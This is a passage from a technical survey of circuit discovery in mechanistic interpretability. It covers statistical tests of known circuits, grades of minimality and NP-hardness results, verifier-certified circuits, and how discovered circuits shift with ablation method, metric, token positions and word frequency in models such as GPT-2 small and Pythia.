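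The backup name movers in IOI show that this matters for real circuits. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted each group of heads in the clean run, the backups appeared more important (an effect of 0.74) than the name movers (0.14). This is because corrupting the name movers activates the backups, which hide the damage. JuntaLearner's scoring can prevent this by holding some later components at their clean values while it corrupts others. Averaged over many choices of which components to hold fixed, the effects became 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups. Across tasks, however, holding all the later heads fixed produced worse rankings in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1. In Qwen3, it improved the net score but lowered the faithfulness and kill scores.

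### Statistical tests of known circuits

A faithfulness of 0.8 is hard to judge without something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the requirements for a circuit into statistical tests with a definite pass or fail. They designed three strict tests:

- **Equivalence.** On a random input, the circuit and the full model should be equally likely to do better. Shi and colleagues allow some tolerance, so the circuit should win on 40% to 60% of inputs.
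- **Independence.** After an experimenter removes the circuit, the remaining model's score on an input should be unrelated to the full model's score on that input. If the scores are still related, the remainder must contain information about the task.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge from the circuit should change its score more than removing an irrelevant edge would. To find out what an irrelevant edge does, they add a random path to the circuit and remove one of its new edges, and repeat this thousands of times. An edge passes unless the test shows that its effect falls short of the top 10% of these random effects.

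They applied the tests to six circuits that other researchers had used as benchmarks:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two transformers compiled from known programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction, two-layer model | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation, four-layer model | fail | fail | unclear |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| Range of years, GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

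The compiled transformers pass every test, as expected, since their circuits are known to be correct. None of the circuits from trained models is equivalent to its model. The IOI circuit comes closest, doing better than the full model on 24% of inputs, compared with 10% for the Python documentation circuit, 7% for the range of years circuit and 3% for the induction circuit.

The equivalence test measures how often the circuit outscores the full model, but not by how much. A circuit that scores slightly lower than the model on every input would fail, while one that scores far too high on half the inputs and far too low on the rest would pass. Failing is therefore weaker evidence against a circuit than it sounds, and passing would be weak evidence for it.

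Passing the independence test means only that Shi and colleagues found no significant relationship, possibly because they had too little data. They did not measure how often the test would miss a real relationship. The induction circuit passed with a p-value of 0.669, based on 40 text sequences.

Their minimality results for the Python circuit conflict. They list it as minimal in the main results, but in the appendix they find that fewer than half of its edges stand out from random ones. The results for the two GPT-2 circuits are clear. About half the edges in the range-of-years circuit and about a fifth of those in the IOI circuit can be removed without making the circuit less faithful. The IOI circuit's faithfulness rose and fell as they removed more edges, probably because some of its heads make the right answer less likely.

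These tests set a very high standard, so Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with random ones built from random paths through the model. The IOI and range-of-years circuits were more faithful than most random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The other two natural circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30% of the edges. This rules out luck, but large random circuits are easier to beat than their size suggests. If a behaviour depends on a few hundred particular edges, a random circuit with 90% of all edges will almost certainly lack some of them.

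Removing any of the four natural circuits did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size drawn from the rest of the model. But for IOI and the range of years, corrupting the circuit alone did more damage than corrupting the entire model, as with the kill score of 1.29 above. This effect disappeared when Shi and colleagues set activations to zero instead of using corrupted inputs. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge the circuit's quality.

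## Smallest circuits, computational hardness and proofs

Shi and colleagues test minimality by removing one edge at a time. A circuit can pass that kind of test and still be several times larger than necessary, because some components cancel each other and can only be removed together. "Minimal" therefore has several meanings, and some kinds of minimal circuit are much harder to find than others.

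### Four grades of minimality

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define four grades. Each assumes a yes-or-no test of faithfulness, such as whether the circuit's output stays within a set distance of the model's. From weakest to strongest, a faithful circuit is:

- quasi-minimal if it contains at least one component whose removal makes it unfaithful
- locally minimal if removing any single component makes it unfaithful
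- subset-minimal if removing any group of components, of whatever size, makes it unfaithful
- cardinally minimal if no faithful circuit anywhere in the network has fewer components

Their example is a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1, and six nodes:

- v1 = x2
- v2 = v3 = x1
- v4 = v5 = x1 ⊕ x2
- v6 = x2 ⊕ x2 = 0

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two values is 1. The output is v1 ⊕ v2 ⊕ v3 ⊕ v4 ⊕ v5 ⊕ v6. Any value XORed with itself gives 0, so v2 cancels v3, v4 cancels v5, and the output is always x2. A circuit keeps some nodes and sets the others to 0. It is faithful if it still gives x2 for all four possible inputs.

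| Circuit | Why it gives x2 | Grade | What happens on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} | both pairs cancel | quasi-minimal | removing v1 leaves 0 |
| {v1, v2, v3} | v2 and v3 cancel | locally minimal | any single removal breaks it, but removing v2 and v3 together doesn't |
| {v2, v4} | x1 ⊕ (x1 ⊕ x2) = x2 | subset-minimal | neither node alone gives x2 |
| {v1} | v1 is x2 | cardinally minimal | nothing smaller works |

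The circuit in the first row, {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5}, is also locally minimal. Removing v2 alone leaves v3 with nothing to cancel it, and removing any other paired node alone likewise leaves its partner uncancelled. The full network is a better example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, because v6 does nothing.

Of the 64 possible sets of nodes, 16 are faithful and five are subset-minimal: {v1} and the four pairs that combine v2 or v3 with v4 or v5. {v1} and {v2, v4} share no nodes. {v1} copies x2, while {v2, v4} reconstructs it from two values that both depend on x1. A researcher who found only {v2, v4} could correctly report that it has no superfluous nodes, but would explain the behaviour differently from someone who found {v1}.

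Pruning one component at a time, as ACDC does, works badly in this example. Whatever the order, it removes v6 and then stops at five nodes, although one would be enough. Hadad and colleagues show that a single pass is only guaranteed to go through a quasi-minimal circuit at some point. Repeating the pass until no more components can be removed guarantees a locally minimal circuit, but the number of tests can grow with the square of the number of components. Here, the extra passes remove nothing more.

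The same thing can happen in an ordinary network with cancelling components. Suppose the output is ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, where ReLU(x) means max(0, x) and x lies between 0 and 1. Removing any one of the three terms changes the output, although removing the first two together does not.

### How hard the search is

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how quickly the computing time of searches for circuits must grow with the size of the network. They analysed MLPs, treating each neuron as a separate component. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³.

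Deciding whether a network has a circuit of at most k neurons that is faithful on one given input is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Here it can do so by running the proposed circuit once and comparing the output with the network's. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and a polynomial-time algorithm for one of them would yield such an algorithm for all of them. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it.

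If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the question becomes Σp2-complete. Σp2 is a class of problems of the form "is there a circuit such that, for all inputs, the outputs agree?", and researchers believe its hardest problems are harder than anything in NP. Even checking a proposed circuit becomes difficult, because it fails if the outputs differ on a single input, and there may be far too many inputs to try. For example, there are 2^784, or about 10^236, possible black-and-white images of 28 × 28 pixels.

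Researchers can efficiently translate any NP-complete problem into a question about whether a logical formula can be true, and solvers for such formulas often work well on large cases. No such translation should exist for the version that covers all inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think the gap between the two versions partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the model on a test set but not on other inputs.

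*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) shows how large the gap can be between matching a model on test data and matching it on every possible input, although it removes inputs rather than parts of a network. Simas studied a digit classifier that reads an image as sixteen blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce its predictions on 510 held-out images, but reproducing them on all 4^16 (about 4.3 billion) possible images took fifteen. For each of the four extra blocks, Simas found a pair of images that showed it was needed. Covering every image was feasible because the classifier is a decision tree, which divides the possible images into boxes with one prediction each, so it was enough to compare the boxes. For an arbitrary system in the form of a compact logic circuit, checking that even one input is unnecessary is coNP-complete. In such problems, it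 is easy to check a given counterexample but hard to rule out all of them.

Adolfi and colleagues classified many other questions that researchers ask about circuits:

| Question | For given inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a faithful circuit of at most k neurons? | NP-complete | Σp2-complete |
| Can removing at most k neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can patching at most k neurons produce the output for another input? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
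| Do some k neurons include at least one from every faithful circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a given group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Find a subset-minimal circuit of any size | open | open |
| Find a quasi-minimal circuit of any size | polynomial time | open |

"Hard" means that a problem is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and "complete" means that it also belongs to the class. The question about surviving removals, which is important for redundancy, becomes manageable if the group of suspected neurons is small, because the difficult part of the computation then depends on the size of the group, not the size of the network.

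Counting the faithful circuits is also intractable, so researchers have no efficient general way to tell whether there are many of them. If there are, a quick search is more likely to find a good one.

### A clique hidden in a network

The proof that the basic question is hard starts from the clique problem, which is NP-complete. The problem is to decide, given a group of people and a list of who knows whom, whether k of them all know each other.

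The proof turns any such list into a network with four layers:

1. One input neuron is always on.
2. Each person has a neuron, which the input neuron switches on.
3. Each pair of people who know each other has a neuron, which fires only if both people's neurons fire.
4. The output neuron fires only if at least k(k − 1)/2 pair neurons fire.

A clique of k people, meaning a group who all know each other, contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs. So a circuit with k person neurons, k(k − 1)/2 pair neurons, the input and the output is faithful if those k people form a clique. No other circuit of that size can work, because fewer than k people don't make enough pairs. For k = 10, the circuit has 10 + 45 + 2 = 57 neurons. A fast method for deciding whether such a network has a faithful circuit of at most k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons would therefore also solve the clique problem quickly.

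Every pair neuron is an AND gate, like f1 in the toy network. A person's neuron contributes nothing by itself, and how much it adds depends on which other people's neurons are already in the circuit.

Shallow networks are no easier, because the construction always has four layers, one input and one output, and all its weights are 0 or 1. Adolfi and colleagues also examined whether the search becomes manageable when certain features are small. They wanted an algorithm whose running time is a fixed power of the network's size multiplied by a factor that depends only on those features. They proved that the problem is W[1]-hard for many features, including depth, the largest weight and even the number of neurons in the circuit, so such an algorithm almost certainly doesn't exist for them. Looking only for tiny circuits therefore helps less than one might hope. For example, a network with 1,000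 neurons has about 2.6 × 10^23 possible sets of ten neurons.

Approximating the smallest circuit is also hard. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of its size. Using randomness or allowing wrong answers in a small number of cases doesn't remove the difficulty. The proof for faithful circuits doesn't rule out a looser guarantee, such as never returning more than twice the smallest number of neurons. For sets of neurons that overlap with every faithful circuit, no polynomial-time algorithm can give even that kind of guarantee unless P = NP.

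### Why the heaviest path is easy

Finding the heaviest path through a graph seems similar, but takes only linear time if the graph has no cycles and every edge has a fixed score. MINAR's path search applies one rule at each node:

best total at v = max over edges u → v of (best total at u + score of u → v)

In GPT-2 small, a search that takes one step per edge finds the best of 2.7 × 10^22 paths in 32,491 steps. This works because the score of an edge u → v doesn't depend on how the path reached u, so the search only needs to keep the best path to u.

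A circuit's faithfulness doesn't split up this way. In the toy network, the edge from f0 to f1 adds 2 to the output if the circuit also contains the edge from x to f1, and nothing otherwise. No fixed score for the edge is right in both cases, so a search can't score it correctly without keeping track of which other edges it has chosen.

Interactions between pairs of components are enough to make it hard to choose the best k components. Suppose that no component has any value alone, but some pairs add 1 to the output when both members are present. To choose the best k, a researcher would have to find out whether there is a set of k components in which every pair adds 1, which is the clique problem. If components had fixed scores and did not interact, the best k would be the k with the highest scores.

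Methods that assign fixed scores therefore avoid the hard problem by finding the heaviest path instead. They can find this path exactly, but whether it explains the behaviour depends on how well fixed scores describe a network whose parts interact.

### An easy target

A quasi-minimal circuit for given inputs is easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues describe an algorithm that puts the components in some order and considers removing the first one, the first two, and so on. The network is faithful with nothing removed and unfaithful with everything removed, so at some point removing one more component must turn a faithful circuit into an unfaithful one. The algorithm finds such a point by binary search, which takes about 15 tests for a graph with 32,491 components.

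However, the answer can be nearly useless. In the XOR network, removing nodes in the order v1 to v6 fails at the first node, so the algorithm returns the entire network. In the opposite order, it removes v6, v5 and v4 in one step and returns {v1, v2, v3}. One-at-a-time pruning can't do this well in any order; the algorithm does better because it happens to remove v4 and v5 together.

Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to find anything stronger in general, since it runs in polynomial time. They think this explains why its circuits often contain superfluous parts and why its results vary so much between tasks and settings.

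### From small networks to transformers

All these proofs concern the worst case. They show that, assuming the usual conjectures, no fast algorithm can work on every MLP. But the proofs use artificial networks, whose weights were chosen to encode a hard problem rather than learned through training. A trained network may have a structure that makes its circuits much easier to find.

Transformers contain MLPs, so Adolfi and colleagues conclude that their results also apply to the search for circuits of individual neurons in language models. The results apply less directly to graphs of heads and whole MLPs, because the proofs treat single neurons as components. They also describe how difficulty grows with network size, so they can't establish how long a search would take on a particular model such as GPT-2 small.

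The proofs also use outputs of 0 or 1 and require the circuit to match exactly, whereas most researchers accept a circuit that recovers, say, 90% of the logit difference. Whether tolerating such errors makes the search easier is an open question.

Adolfi and colleagues doubt that trained networks are easy cases, because existing methods often return circuits that are unfaithful or too large. This is weak evidence, since inaccurate gradient estimates or an unsuitable metric can also produce a poor circuit, even when a good one would be easy to find. Redundancy could make the search easier, because a quick method has more chances to find a faithful circuit when the network contains many. But each of those circuits would be a competing explanation of the same behaviour.

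These hardness results are most useful for checking claims about methods. A claim that a fast method finds the smallest circuit in any network is almost certainly wrong. The method could still find the smallest circuit in networks with a particular structure, but its designers need to identify that structure and show that trained models have it.

### When greedy pruning is enough

Monotonicity is one helpful kind of structure. A faithfulness test is monotonic if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The XOR test is not monotonic, because adding v2 to the faithful circuit {v1} makes it unfaithful.

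Hadad and colleagues prove that if the test is monotonic, a single pass of one-at-a-time pruning always ends with a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the final circuit C contained a smaller faithful circuit C′, and let c be a component in C but not in C′. When the algorithm tested c, the circuit without c still contained all of C′, so by monotonicity it was faithful. The algorithm would therefore have removed c, contradicting c's presence in C.

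Ordinary faithfulness tests are often not monotonic, meaning that a circuit that passes can fail once a component is added. For example, adding a negative name mover to an IOI circuit can push its output away from the model's. Hadad and colleagues found a stricter test that is monotonic. The circuit must match the model on every input in some region, even when the removed components take any values that inputs from that region, or a larger one, could produce. Adding a component to the circuit restricts that component to the value it computes. This cannot widen the range of possible outputs, so a faithful circuit stays faithful.

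The proof also assumes that the permitted values can occur in any combination. If one input produces a certain value in one component and a second input produces a certain value in another, some input in the region must produce both values together. Trained networks will often violate this assumption, because all their neurons respond to the same input and their values are related.

In the XOR network, nodes v2 and v3 are always equal, so their values don't mix freely. If we let each removed node take either of its possible values independently, changing any one of v1, v2, v3, v4 or v5 flips the output, so the only faithful circuits are {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} and the full network. The test is now monotonic and pruning finds the smallest circuit, but that circuit has five nodes instead of one. The stricter test counts components that cancel each other as necessary, which is reasonable for someone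 who wants to know everything that could affect the output, but not for someone who wants the shortest explanation.

### Blocking sets

Subset-minimal circuits can still be larger than the smallest one. To find the smallest, Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets, which are groups of components. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set. If the faithfulness test is monotonic, a group is a blocking set exactly when removing it from the full model makes the model unfaithful.

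Every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from every blocking set. Any circuit that does is faithful, because the components outside an unfaithful circuit form a blocking set that it misses. The smallest faithful circuit is therefore the smallest set of components that includes at least one from every blocking set, known in computer science as a minimum hitting set.

Suppose a behaviour needs component a and at least one of p and q, as in an OR gate. Removing a breaks the behaviour, and so does removing p and q together, so the smallest blocking sets are {a} and {p, q}. The minimum hitting sets, {a, p} and {a, q}, are the smallest circuits. The blocking sets contain more information than either circuit because they show that p and q are interchangeable, whereas {a, p} omits q and {a, q} omits p.

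The algorithm first tests each component on its own, then every pair, then every group of three, skipping groups that contain a blocking set it has already found. After each round it computes the minimum hitting set. If this set is a faithful circuit, it is the smallest one. Otherwise, its size is a lower bound on the size of the smallest faithful circuit, so a researcher can tell how much larger than the optimum a circuit found by greedy pruning might be.

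Finding a minimum hitting set is NP-complete, but modern solvers can often do it. The main obstacle is the number of groups to test. A network with 34 neurons has 6,579 groups of up to three neurons, while GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, which form 5.7 trillion groups of three.

Hadad and colleagues ran the search with groups of up to three on 50 images of handwritten digits, using the 34-neuron network. In some cases the size of the greedy circuit matched the lower bound, which proves that the circuit was the smallest possible if the test is monotonic. But they took the values for all the removed neurons from a single nearby image, which doesn't ensure that the values mix freely. The minimality guarantees therefore depend on an assumption that the experiments don't establish.

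### Certified circuits

Proving that a circuit is faithful over a whole region of inputs requires a different tool from running it on examples. Neural-network verifiers are programs that try to prove that a network's output stays within certain limits for every input in a region. They calculate bounds on each layer's output, and divide the region into smaller pieces when the bounds are too loose.

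Verifiers normally examine one network, but checking faithfulness requires comparing the circuit with the full model. Hadad and colleagues therefore build a single network that feeds the same input to the full model and to a copy with every component outside the circuit set to zero. The circuit is certified if the verifier proves that the two outputs differ by at most a tolerance δ for every input in the region, including untested ones.

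They used this check to prune components one at a time, removing each only when the verifier could prove that the smaller circuit still matched. For comparison, they ran the same pruning but tested each step only on the images themselves. Each circuit covered three inputs, and the region around each input allowed every pixel to change slightly, by up to 0.015 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles). The other tasks were classifying handwritten digits (MNIST), classifying German traffic signs (GTSRB) and steering an aircraft along a taxiway (TaxiNet).

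| Task | Components in the model | Circuit size, tested on examples | Certified circuit size | Robustness of circuits tested on examples | Time, examples | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

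A filter is a group of neurons that detects the same pattern in different parts of an image. The robustness column gives the share of circuits that stayed within the tolerance throughout the region, excluding cases where the verifier ran out of time. Certified circuits score 100% by construction. The other circuits did badly, even though all of them had passed the test on the original images. More than half of those for CIFAR-10 failed on some image that a person could hardly distinguish from the original.

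The circuits tested only on examples failed mostly because they left components out. On MNIST, they were missing an average of 4.1 neurons that the certified circuits contained, and had only 0.8 extra.

Certified circuits stay small only if the region of inputs they are certified over is small. When Hadad and colleagues let MNIST pixels change by up to 0.05 instead of 0.01, the certified circuits grew to 28.8 of the 34 neurons. None of the circuits tested on examples was robust over this larger region. At the original region size, reducing the tolerance from 2.0 to 0.5 logits also increased the certified circuits from 15.8 to 22.0 neurons.

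### Certifying the replacement values

Each circuit in the table sets removed components to zero, so its certificate doesn't cover other replacement values. Hadad and colleagues address this with a second paired network, in which the circuit runs on the original image while the full model runs on a nearby image and supplies the values for the removed components. The verifier must prove that the circuit's output stays close to the model's original output for every nearby image. A version with three branches also varies the circuit's input.

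Circuits found with zero or mean ablation often failed this check. On CIFAR-10, 46.4% of the zero-ablation circuits and 33.3% of the mean-ablation circuits were robust. The certified circuits contained about 66 of the 72 filters, so they hardly narrow down where the computation happens. On MNIST, however, they were smaller than the zero-ablation circuits, with 17 neurons instead of 20.

The circuits are probably smaller because the replacement is mild, much milder than a corrupted input in a language-model experiment. A nearly identical image produces nearly identical activations, so a removed neuron keeps almost its original value. A neuron essential for recognising a digit could pass as removable because its value barely changes within the region. In one run, an empty circuit satisfied the combined test with three branches, and Hadad and colleagues excluded that case from their results.

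### How far proofs reach

The MNIST network in these experiments has 10,479 parameters, and the largest graph has 72 components. GPT-2 small has over 100 million parameters. At the CIFAR-10 rate of about 41 seconds per component, greedy pruning would take around 15 days to go through 32,491 edges. The greater obstacle is that each proof would become much harder, because attention multiplies activations together and the bounds loosen from layer to layer. According to Hadad and colleagues, verifiers now handle some image networks with millions of parameters, but transformers remain a major challenge.

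Tan and colleagues describe another approach, which uses a mechanistic explanation of a model to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. They noted in August 2026 that this approach and certified circuits both still worked only on small models. They also point out that a certificate doesn't identify a unique correct circuit. In the XOR network, for example, a verifier could certify either {v1} or {v2, v4} when the removed nodes are set to zero.

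Researchers can also design models to make such proofs easier. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses automated solvers to check whether a circuit makes the same decisions as a short symbolic program on every input in a stated set. If it doesn't, the solver can return an input on which they disagree. The solver checks small circuits directly. For circuits that are too hard to encode, it checks a simpler substitute, so the proof covers only the substitute.

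*Certified Circuits* (2026) uses "certified" differently, to mean a guarantee about the search instead of the output. The method repeats circuit discovery on versions of the dataset with random examples deleted, and leaves components undecided if their inclusion is too unstable. It then guarantees that a limited number of edits to the dataset would not change the circuit. A circuit with this guarantee could still fail on an image between two of the examples, which is the kind of failure that the verifier rules out.

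## How the circuit changes with the set-up

A certificate covers one graph, one way of replacing the removed parts and one range of inputs. Researchers who choose differently often find a different circuit for the same behaviour in the same model. Sometimes they find a different one just by repeating the search. They usually compare two circuits by their overlap:

overlap = (edges in both circuits) / (edges in at least one of them)

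This measure is strict, because two circuits of 100 edges each that share 50 have an overlap of only 33%. It also weights all edges equally.

### The replacement value and the metric

Suppose a researcher studying the toy network drops every edge whose corruption changes the output by less than 1. With a clean input of 2 and a corrupted input of 0, corrupting the edge from x to f1 lowers the output from 8 to 6, so the researcher keeps the edge. With a corrupted input of 1.5, the output falls only to 7.5, so the researcher drops the edge, even though the network hasn't changed.

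*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect for ACDC on IOI in GPT-2 small. At the same threshold, the circuits had 353 edges on average when ACDC replaced the removed signals with corrupted values, and 2,195 when it replaced them with zeros. Both kinds of circuit scored the right name higher than the wrong one about 90% of the time.

A circuit found with one replacement value may also fail with another. Bayat Makou and colleagues used corrupted inputs to find circuits for a copying task in five Pythia models, a family of open language models. When tested with corrupted inputs, the circuits were 88% to 96% accurate in all but the smallest model. When the replacement values were zeros, accuracy fell to near chance in the three largest models. When they were means, it ranged from 14% to 68% across the five. They also cite Miller and colleagues,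 who found in 2024 that faithfulness scores depend on the ablation method and that a circuit with a good average score can still fail on individual inputs.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* makes the choice of replacement value less arbitrary by setting a removed component's output to the constant that keeps the model's loss lowest. A constant removes all the information the component carried about the prompt, while using the component's output on a corrupted sentence removes only the information that differs between the two prompts. The two methods may therefore find different circuits.

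The circuit also depends on the metric. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with different random seeds and two training targets: matching the model's probabilities for every possible next token (KL divergence), or only giving the right answer.

| Task and target | Average edges | Accuracy | Lowest overlap between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, match all probabilities | 499 | 97.0% | 34% |
| IOI, give the right answer | 320 | 98.7% | 6% |
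| Python documentation, match all probabilities | 3,428 | 88.3% | 34% |
| Python documentation, give the right answer | 1,749 | 99.8% | 11% |

The stricter target leaves less freedom in choosing edges, so the runs agree more. Larger circuits also overlap more by chance, but at these sizes chance accounts for at most about 5 percentage points.

### Token positions

Most automatic methods add up each edge's scores over all the tokens in a prompt. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this goes wrong. An edge that scores 100 at one token and −100 at another gets a total of zero, although it matters a lot at both. An edge that scores 2 at a single token ranks below one that scores 1.5 at each of two tokens, for a total of 3.

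Two problems with combining EAP scores across positions affect which edges rank highest for IOI in GPT-2 small. Letting opposite signs cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, while recomputing the same ranking on different prompts changed only 3.9%. Adding up scores over positions instead of taking the largest changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6% for different prompts.

Their own method scores every edge separately at each position. Attention requires a separate calculation because heads carry information between positions. To score the link from an earlier token to a head at a later one, they replace just one key, query or value vector, recompute the head's output exactly, and multiply the change by the gradient, as in EAP.

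Prompts also vary in length, so the seventh token may be a name in one and a verb in another. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide prompts into labelled spans. For example, when the task is to complete a range of years, "war" and "Black Plague" are both labelled as the subject. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to define the spans, and this worked better when they gave it the tokens that most influenced the model under study.

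On that task, the new circuits were as faithful as ordinary ones with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Results were similar for IOI and for a test of gender bias in Llama-3-8B. Part of the saving comes from counting an edge separately at each position. An ordinary circuit has to include an edge at every position, so an edge that matters at only one token of a 15-token prompt adds 15 to the total. A diagram of the ordinary circuit wouldn't necessarily look more complicated.

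The analyst also has to choose the spans. For the range of years, people put the first two digits of the starting year in one span and the last two in another, and so did Claude when it was told which tokens were important. Without that information, Claude put all four digits in one span. The circuits found with this single span were less faithful at small sizes but more faithful at large ones.

### Rare words and common words

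Prompt changes that seem irrelevant to the task can also change the circuit. When Chen and colleagues replaced only the names in IOI sentences, EAP selected different edges, and larger circuits overlapped less.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this more thoroughly. Their prompts contain five random words, a sixth word, ten distractors, and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the sixth word. The task is always the same, but the words come from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture. For each of these five conditions, they ran ACDC on three fresh sets of prompts in each of the five models, which had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This produced 75 circuits and took about 736 GPU hours.

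Circuits for the same band overlapped more than circuits for different bands, but only by 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points. In the largest model, the overlap was 38.5% within bands and 36.6% between them. So most of the variation was unrelated to how common the words were. Only 21% to 27% of that model's edges appeared in all three circuits for a band, yet each circuit worked about equally well on the prompts used to find the others.

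One experiment tested whether the differences between bands mattered by adding edges specific to one band to the core of edges found in all five conditions and measuring the gain in accuracy. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 75.6 points on that band and 73.3 points on the others. Adding the same number of random edges instead raised accuracy by one point.

Bayat Makou and colleagues say they added only edges found in a single condition, but that doesn't quite fit their results. The gains equal the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, and they report elsewhere that single-condition edges contribute almost nothing. They probably restored all of the circuit's edges outside the core. The test would then show that whole circuits transfer between bands, which is still evidence against separate mechanisms for rare and common words. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions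 were enough to close 99% of the gap in the four larger models.

In the largest model, circuits transferred less well from common words to rare ones than the other way round. Circuits for the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on common words, while circuits for the two more common bands were 71.7% accurate on rare ones. The rare-word circuits were somewhat larger, which may explain the difference. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, circuits again transferred well between bands, but the asymmetry mostly reversed.

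Failing to find separate mechanisms is informative only if the test can detect them when they exist. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token: copy a word from the prompt, or look up the answer in a memorised table. In six of these models, direct ablation confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and table lookup relied on MLPs. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% on average, compared with 21% for different rules, and edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The method can therefore detect a difference this clear, though competing mechanisms in a model trained on ordinary text might be harder to separate.

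The result also depends on how finely researchers compare circuits. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit, even edges the search rejected. In the largest Pythia model, this raised the accuracy of the five-condition core from 12% to about 97%, so researchers who evaluated circuits this way would have concluded that the core was nearly complete.

When a model's circuits differ between tasks, its behaviour can differ too. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. For each type, he scored every edge in Gemma-2-2B, then compared the rankings across types. The types fell into about five families, and problems with a longer first number were in different families from those with a longer second number. A model that had fully learned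 addition would treat these problems alike, but swapping the lengths sometimes changed Gemma-2-2B's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

This suggests that the model uses different methods for the two kinds of problem, but doesn't prove it, because the ranking covers all 79,000 edges, most of which are unimportant. A more direct test would be to run each family's circuit on the other families' problems, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did with their bands.

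### Nearly separate circuits for the same task

Chen and colleagues searched for alternative circuits without changing the model, task or tests. They used DiscoGP, which sets removed signals to zero. After finding one circuit, they ran the search again with an extra loss term that penalised reusing its edges.

For IOI in GPT-2 small, this gave a circuit A with 1,158 edges and a circuit B with 1,289. Both chose the right name every time. They shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%, compared with 18.5% for two circuits found without the penalty. On eight other benchmarks, covering grammar and Python documentation, the overlaps were between 5% and 11%, and every circuit was over 91% accurate.

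Chen and colleagues describe the 4.1% overlap in edges as close to chance, but the circuits share twice as many edges as two random sets of the same sizes, which would share about 46. The overlap in nodes was much higher, at 64%, but this means little because each circuit uses around 70% of the nodes, and random sets that large would overlap by about 54%.

They argue that both circuits are already active when the model runs normally, unlike backup heads, which take over only after damage. Their own removal test makes this doubtful. Removing A from the full model reduced accuracy to 46%, about chance, although 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges were still in place. B works perfectly when everything else is set to zero, so either the 96 edges it shares with A are essential, or signals from the rest of the damaged model interfere with it. The search also favoured this drop in accuracy, because DiscoGP's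 completeness loss rewards it.

Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times. With the overlap penalty, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in all 20. Those 11 edges were over 90% accurate by themselves, so they look very much like a common core, though Chen and colleagues take the small overlap as evidence that the circuits have none. The overlap between 20 circuits can be small even if they are noisy copies of one another. If each search had a 90% chance of finding a given edge, all 20 would find it only 12% of the time.

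### A circuit of three edges

Chen and colleagues found that a chain of three of those 11 edges was 86.7% accurate on IOI. It runs from the input to the first MLP, then to the value input of head 10.7, and then to the output.

Wang and colleagues had classified head 10.7 as a negative name mover, which lowers the right answer's logit in the full model. Its central role here probably comes from the ablation method. With its query and key inputs set to zero, the head's attention can't depend on the tokens, so it should be spread evenly over the sentence. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so a head that lowers the logits of the tokens it attends to would lower "John" more, leaving "Mary" with the higher logit. If this is right, the circuit solves the task by counting names, unlike the full model.

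They also removed these edges from the full model. Removing any one left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. They don't explain this result, which is strange because removing one edge already breaks the chain. When they prohibited all three edges, the search could no longer find a circuit with over 80% accuracy for IOI as a whole, but it did find good circuits when they split the sentences by the order of the names.

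They conclude that the three edges only seem indispensable because IOI combines two tasks. However, splitting the sentences also makes the problem easier. The answer is always the first name in one group and always the second in the other, so a circuit for either group can pick a name by position without detecting which one is repeated.

### Counting all the possible circuits

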